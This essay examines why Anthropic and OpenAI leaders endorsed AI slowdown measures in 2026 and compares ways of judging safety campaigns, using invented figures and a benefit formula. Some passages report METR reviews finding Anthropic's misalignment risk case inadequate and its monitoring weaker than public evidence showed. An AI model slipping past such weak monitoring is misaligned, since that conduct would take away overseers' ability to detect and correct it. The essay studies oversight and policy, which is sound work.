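The employees' letter may have mattered more by showing each company how many people at its rivals felt the same way. John Schulman wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate. That would be useful to an executive who fears being the only one to slow down. Altman said in a podcast interview on 28 July that AI development might need pacing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported on the letter the same day, so Altman could have been responding to the letter, the break-in or both.

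State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions on 9 September, to be answered by 1 October. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a second senator wrote the next day and that Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI".

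These letters went to OpenAI, but Anthropic acted first. If the letters had been the main cause, one would expect OpenAI to have acted first. The federal government was also divided. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the essay, so an executive who mainly wanted to please Washington had a reason to keep quiet. Still, the letters may have made Altman quicker to agree, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on the day Hawley wrote.

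Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts were viewed more than 150 million times, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win would lead to.

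Coxon can't have caused the leaders' interest in slowing down, because they had already expressed it. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", and Altman called the essay "an important post" (The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*). Coxon also thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

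Coxon's resignation is a better explanation of why so much happened that week. After he resigned, some employees urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, according to Isaac and Conger's interviews for *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", which suggests that Coxon had made an existing worry harder for managers to ignore. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. It doesn't name Coxon, though Infobae observed that it repeats his diagnosis point by point. Amodei could have drafted the 3,800 words in those four days, or he could have written them earlier and chosen when to publish.

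Little public evidence connects that year's street protests with the pledges. None of the leaders promised the conditional pause that the protesters had demanded. If the protests had been a major cause, the leaders' statements would probably have come closer to that demand.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its offering when Amodei wrote. A leading company may gain from rules that hold every company in its current position. The Indian Express reported that David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name".

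The theory doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's rivals agreed so quickly, since a company that is behind has little to gain from locking in the current ranking. Talk of slowing down could also put investors off, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures might cause it to lose ground to competitors and reduce its revenue. The company was still raising the subject after it had sold its shares, when Amodei called for legislation and announced a training delay 11 days after the listing. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original start date and that Anthropic will decide when the delay ends. The listing may have influenced the timing or tone of the September essay, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

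On this evidence, the break-in and the leaders' view of their own models best explain why they were ready to talk about slowing down, and Coxon's resignation probably helps explain why they spoke in the second week of September. The employees' letter gave them a phrase and perhaps some reassurance about their rivals. This ranking could change if drafts or internal messages became public.

OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators is easier to explain. Altman made the pledge within hours of Amodei making his, so Amodei's essay was clearly the immediate cause. Altman may have wanted to avoid looking less careful than a rival competing for the same researchers. Amodei's reasons for choosing that commitment are less clear, but he named METR as a suitable evaluator. METR had spent years learning to do such work, and Amodei could hardly have offered the access so quickly if no credible organisation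 had been ready to use it.

### When incidents make campaigns grow

The break-in and the resignation affected the campaigns as well as the companies. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. A 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before joined Pull the Plug after the same two events.

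A chart would therefore show sign-ups and company statements rising together even if no executive had noticed PauseAI. Amodei's essay came out in the same week as Coxon's warning, so it may itself have sent some people to the group. The same problem arose with the women's movement and Congress, where a third factor caused both trends.

The campaigns may still have achieved something. Judging them fairly means imagining the same summer with the break-in but without the campaigns. Suppose the chance of a pledge was as follows (the numbers are again invented):

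| | No campaign | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 5% | 10% |
| Incident | 50% | 70% |

Without an incident, the campaign raises the chance of a pledge by 5 percentage points. With one, it adds 20, because the campaigners have a specific demand ready when executives are looking for something to do. The incident adds 60 points if there is a campaign. The 20 and the 60 add up to 80 points, but the chance of a pledge rose by only 65, from 5 per cent to 70. The 15-point difference is the extra effect that the campaign and the incident had only in combination, which is counted once for each of them. It is therefore a mistake to divide credit for a pledge into shares that must add up to 100 per cent.

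This also means a campaign may look useless for years and still have been worth running. If its organisers can't predict the next incident, they have to prepare their demand and contacts before it happens.

### Who writes the record?

Most of what outsiders know about a campaign comes from people with a stake in whether it gets credit. Campaigners publicise their victories and seldom report on marches that changed nothing. Executives tend to describe any concession as their own idea, because admitting that the company gave way would encourage more campaigns. Altman's explanation of the August slowdown fits that pattern, but he would have given the same explanation if it were true.

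A campaigner's press release may overstate the campaign's influence much more than a company's denial understates it, or the reverse, so averaging the two accounts gives no better answer. Journalists' sources have biases too. An employee who talks to a reporter about pressure for a slowdown is more likely than most of their colleagues to want one.

Before a campaign begins, campaigners could ask independent forecasters how likely the company is to make the change within a year, both with the campaign and without it. If the forecasters put the chance without it at 80 per cent, the campaigners could not later present a win as mostly their own work, while an estimate of 5 per cent would make it hard for the company to claim that it had always planned to act. Forecasters can be badly wrong about AI, and they would not have been asked to consider an unexpected event such as a break-in at Hugging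 Face. But they would have given their estimates before anyone could claim or deny credit for the result.

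## Should success be measured by promises, conduct or reduced risk?

People who agree about how much a campaign changed a company can still disagree about whether the campaign succeeded. Some count the promises campaigners win, others look at what companies do, and others consider only how much safer the public becomes. Some ask whether campaigners are now better placed to win their next demand. The measures Anthropic announced in November 2026 are a good test of these views, because forecasters have estimated how much time the measures gain.

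### What Anthropic announced

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

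Smaller research projects continued in the meantime. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also begun to confine its most sensitive models to computers that few people can use.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may still use it for security and safety research. Because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, the wait gives human researchers time to study each new model first. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

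Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. The blogger at Tech Trenches was less impressed because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run for more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November as the delay was beginning. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

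### How much time do the measures buy?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) contains estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Two of the group's milestones are AI that fully automates AI research by matching the best human researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
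|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks to automated AI research; about 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months to automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |

The estimate for the six-week delay is so low largely because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the training run that starts in January can use them. By this estimate, each day of delay to the run puts off dangerous capabilities by less than two hours. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

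The 14-day wait slows research directly, because a new model can't help build the next one until the wait ends. The estimate assumes the wait stays in place throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, the group assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The figures are medians of very wide ranges, so they're more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

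The estimates also leave out part of Anthropic's reason for wanting the six weeks, because they measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. A company that has spent six weeks improving its security may be better prepared for those capabilities even if they are delayed by only two days.

A costly act that gains little time can also be worthwhile if it sets a precedent. Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards the law he wants, and Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice. A company that tries the wait will learn, for example, how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research, which legislators would need to know. Suppose the experiment made a law with the longer wait 5 percentage points more likely. Five per cent of two months is three days, so the precedent would achieve as much as the training delay itself. The 5 points are an invented figure,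 and the true one could be zero if no other company or legislator takes notice.

### Counting promises

Stop the AI Race treats a public promise as worth winning in itself, since its main demand is that company leaders commit to a conditional pause. The best argument for this view is that anyone can see a promise and hold the company to it. Even a doubted promise can put some pressure on a company, as Williams and Freund argued about Anthropic's old commitment to pause.

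One company's promises can also spread to laws and to other companies. Williams and Freund note that voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the European Union's AI Act and the American state laws. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are more effective than its own and cost about the same. A campaign that gets Google to adopt a good safeguard could therefore improve Anthropic's safeguards too.

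The strongest objection to measuring success by promises is that a company can benefit from a promise and then withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Other developers that copied the promise may then copy the withdrawal.

Even a withdrawn promise is useful, because critics can show exactly what the company gave up. If Anthropic had never promised to pause, nobody could have embarrassed it for changing its mind. But the embarrassment didn't stop the company, which is a reason to count a promise as a useful step rather than as success.

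The November measures add little to a count of promises. Anthropic had decided on the training delay before Amodei announced it. The waiting period applies to a specific action and lasts a set number of days, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and has not committed to continuing the experiment. Neither measure is a conditional pause, and Amodei rejected pausing in the same essay.

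### Counting conduct

Amodei prefers that Anthropic be judged by what it has done. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode listed actions that made him question the company's commitment to safety, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws.

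Amodei answered by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support. Its biology filters are so strict that they block some legitimate research, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. It also had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Amodei believes this delay probably erased much of a several-month lead.

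The Mythos delay is a good reason to count conduct. It lasted about four months and gave other companies time to secure their systems, but an observer who looked only at promises might miss it. Conduct is also harder to fake than a promise because it usually requires a greater sacrifice.

But a large company does so many things that its defenders and critics can each compile an accurate list and reach opposite conclusions. Amodei thought that Anthropic's costly actions far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list, and he defended several of those failings as ordinary business. Mowshowitz agreed that the actions were costly, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to act. There is no common unit for comparing a strict biology filter with a $500 billion computing deal.

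This problem is smaller when judging a campaign than when judging a whole company, because the observer only has to check the conduct that campaigners asked for. For example, a campaign for outside testing succeeds on this criterion if the company admits testers and gives them enough time, regardless of how much it spends on computers.

Checking whether a company has kept a promise can be difficult, sometimes even for the company itself, which may sincerely report that it has and be wrong. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the automated filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse.

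Conduct is also an imperfect guide to safety. Amodei describes the six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If Lifland is right, judging the benefit by the size of the sacrifice would greatly overestimate how much time the delay gains.

### Counting only reduced risk

The AI Futures Project sees the main goal as stopping anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but its measures are very small by that standard.

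The argument for judging campaigns by reduced risk is that campaigners want promises and better conduct in order to reduce harm. A campaign that wins both without making anyone safer has therefore failed at its purpose. Counting only reduced risk also keeps observers from crediting a campaign for a well-written policy that protects no one.

Reduced risk is hard to measure because nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Even expert judgements of that risk are little help in working out what a particular commitment achieved, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low.

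Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models was low. Their best guess was that this was true as of July 2026, but they thought it was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

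METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Since Anthropic accepted such criticism, it was probably not suppressing anything much worse.

A weak model may be safe even if its developer has broken every promise, so low risk need not mean that a safety commitment worked. Suppose a weak model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.09 per cent chance with them. The safeguards reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A later, more capable model has a 10 per cent chance without safeguards and a 4 per cent chance with them, a reduction of 6 points. The risk with safeguards is more than forty times higher for the later model, but the safeguards reduce risk by 600 times as much. Anyone who looked only at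 the level of risk would wrongly conclude that the safeguards worked better on the weak model.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If the models' limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection may not last long.

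People who favour judging campaigns by reduced risk can reply that a rough estimate of that reduction is more useful than an exact count of promises or of actions that required sacrifice. Lifland's figures support this reply. They are very uncertain, but they suggest that campaigners who want to gain time should prioritise a longer waiting period over another delay to a single training run, which neither count would have shown. Such estimates are therefore more useful for choosing demands than for declaring that a campaign has succeeded.

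### Counting campaigners' strength

Some people would count the press coverage and allies that Trazzi's hunger strike gained as a success in themselves. On this view, a campaign succeeds if it leaves the movement better able to put pressure on companies that refuse its demands. That ability matters most when current demands are modest, because the most important promises may concern models that don't exist yet.

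Judging a movement by its strength can lead to odd verdicts. The American women's movement declined after it won the vote, so judged by strength alone, one of its greatest victories was a setback. Strength can also grow because the problem is getting worse. PauseAI gained volunteers after the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in was not a success for AI safety. Counting members or press articles also rewards a group for promoting itself.

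Defenders of measuring a campaign's strength can answer that strength matters only for what it later wins. They would treat a rise in membership as a forecast of later wins and check whether those wins came. If PauseAI has ten times as many volunteers in two years and companies still refuse every demand, the extra volunteers did not give it the power they were expected to bring.

The November measures probably strengthened some campaigners and weakened others. People who want Congress to require embedded evaluators, or to let the government block dangerous models, can now quote the head of a leading developer in support. Employees at other companies can ask why their own employer has no waiting period. Trazzi's group gained much less, because its opponents can quote Amodei saying that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

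### Can winning do harm?

A concession can reassure legislators and the public enough that they stop asking for a law. The cocoa industry's voluntary protocol replaced a bill in this way. Some critics fear that embedded evaluators will have the same effect on AI legislation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but the objection about authority still applies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*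 (2026) also points out that evaluators have access only because company policy allows it.

So far, METR's work inside Anthropic has alarmed people more than it has reassured them. Mother Jones describes METR's November findings on the speed of AI development as the most influential new evidence behind a wave of warnings from safety researchers. The findings had this effect even though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Amodei has also used Anthropic's voluntary steps to argue for legislation, including a legal duty to admit evaluators.

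A weak law could reassure people too. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and outside testing, but points out that the major developers already test their models before release. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that would be hard for a determined company to game. If campaigners won such a rule and Congress then moved on, companies might carry on much as before.

Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of how large the reassurance effect would have to be to cancel the gain from Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. That wait would delay automated AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. If the voluntary wait made a law requiring the longer one 25 percentage points less likely, the expected loss would also be about two weeks. This calculation favours the voluntary wait, because it assumes that Anthropic keeps to it throughout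 and ignores that a law would bind every developer.

The other danger is that a careful company loses ground to less careful ones. If a rival is one week behind Anthropic and Anthropic slows down by two weeks, the world gains at most a week before another company reaches the same point, and that company may have weaker safeguards. American developers are close enough together for this to be a real concern.

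It is hard to argue, though, that the training delay both achieves almost nothing and gives rivals a large advantage. If Anthropic's research continues almost as fast as before, its rivals gain only a few days in the race for dangerous capabilities. They could gain more in sales if Anthropic's next product comes out six weeks late, which might eventually affect how much each company can spend on research. A delay long enough to improve safety substantially would also give rivals a larger advantage, unless they had to delay too.

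### A formula for comparing campaigns

Campaigners with limited time have to choose between demands, and a simple formula can help them compare:

expected benefit = added probability of the promise × share kept × years it lasts × share of the industry covered × yearly effect

The added probability is how much the campaign raises the company's chance of making the promise. The yearly effect is the benefit in one year if the whole industry kept the promise in full.

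One invented campaign asks ten developers, which together make up half the industry, to publish summaries of their safety tests. Another asks a single developer, with a fifth of the industry, to let outside evaluators hold back a release. In this example, if every company adopted them, published summaries would prevent 2 serious incidents a year and letting evaluators hold back releases would prevent 50.

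| | Ten weak promises | One strong promise |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability of each promise | 60% | 15% |
| Share kept | 90% | 60% |
| Years it lasts | 4 | 3 |
| Share of the industry covered | 50% | 20% |
| Yearly effect if the whole industry complied | 2 incidents | 50 incidents |
| Expected benefit | 2.16 incidents prevented | 2.7 incidents prevented |

The campaign for weak promises would, on average, win six more than companies would have made anyway. The campaign for a strong promise would add only 0.15 of a promise on average, and it will probably end with none. A funder who counted promises would choose the first campaign, even though the second has the higher expected benefit because the strong promise would prevent so many more incidents.

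### Where the formula misleads

The result depends heavily on the yearly effect, which is also the number people know least about. The strong promise scores higher only if it would prevent more than 40 incidents a year across the industry. If reasonable guesses range from 5 to 100, its expected benefit ranges from 0.27 to 5.4 incidents, and the formula can't be used to tell which campaign is better. It does help locate the disagreement, because people who disagree about the campaigns may agree on everything except whether the effect is above or below 40.

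The formula also assumes that covering half the industry brings half the benefit, which is wrong for some of the worst risks. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and a thief needs to steal only one. If nine guard their weights perfectly, the thief can still steal from the tenth. By the formula, the campaign would have achieved 90 per cent of the possible benefit, when it might have achieved almost none. Persuading the tenth company would then be worth more than persuading the other nine, even if it were small.

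Measuring the share of a promise that was kept has a similar problem. A company that lets evaluators test nine of its ten models has kept 90 per cent of a promise to let them test all ten. But if it withheld the tenth because that model was the most dangerous, the public has lost much more than a tenth of the protection.

Campaigners could also choose easy demands to raise their scores. Suppose the group seeking test summaries asks the same ten companies for a statement of principles instead. The companies readily agree, so the group claims an added probability of 90 per cent, full compliance and a duration of ten years. It then guesses that such statements would prevent one incident a year across the industry. Its score rises from 2.16 to 4.5, although the statements may prevent nothing. The group could defend every number except its guess about incidents, which nobody could easily disprove.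 A funder should therefore get the estimate of the effect from someone who gains nothing from a high score, and ask which harder demands the group considered and why it dropped them.

The formula also leaves out precedents and harms. A campaign should get extra credit if it makes a good law more likely and lose credit if it weakens support for one. Funders can add separate terms for these effects, but those estimates will also be guesses.

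### Setting the criteria in advance

Campaigners can make it harder to redefine success later by publishing their criteria before they begin. These would include the demand, the weakest version of it they would accept, the evidence they would need to see, and who will judge that evidence. They should also say what result would count as failure, because if the criteria describe only successes, any result can be counted as one.

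Reviews of a promise need to continue until keeping it requires a sacrifice. For Anthropic's measures, an observer can ask in January 2027 whether the company has started the training run and what it improved during the delay. When Anthropic finishes its next frontier model, METR's staff inside the company might be able to check whether it waited 14 days. A year after the announcement, the observer can ask whether Anthropic still applies the wait and whether any rival or legislature has adopted one.

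Campaigns should schedule some reviews around events instead of dates. A campaign for outside testing might hold a review the first time testers find a serious problem shortly before a release. That could happen within two months or not for three years, and an earlier review would reveal little about whether the company changes its plans in response to test results.

Criteria can also go out of date. A group might have asked in 2024 for tests that the newest models now pass too easily for the results to mean much. If it kept its original criteria, it could end up praising a company for running those tests. The group should be free to add better criteria, as long as it keeps reporting on the old ones and explains the change. Without those conditions, it could drop any criterion that the company was about to fail, much as a company can rewrite a safety policy just before the policy would restrict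 what it does.
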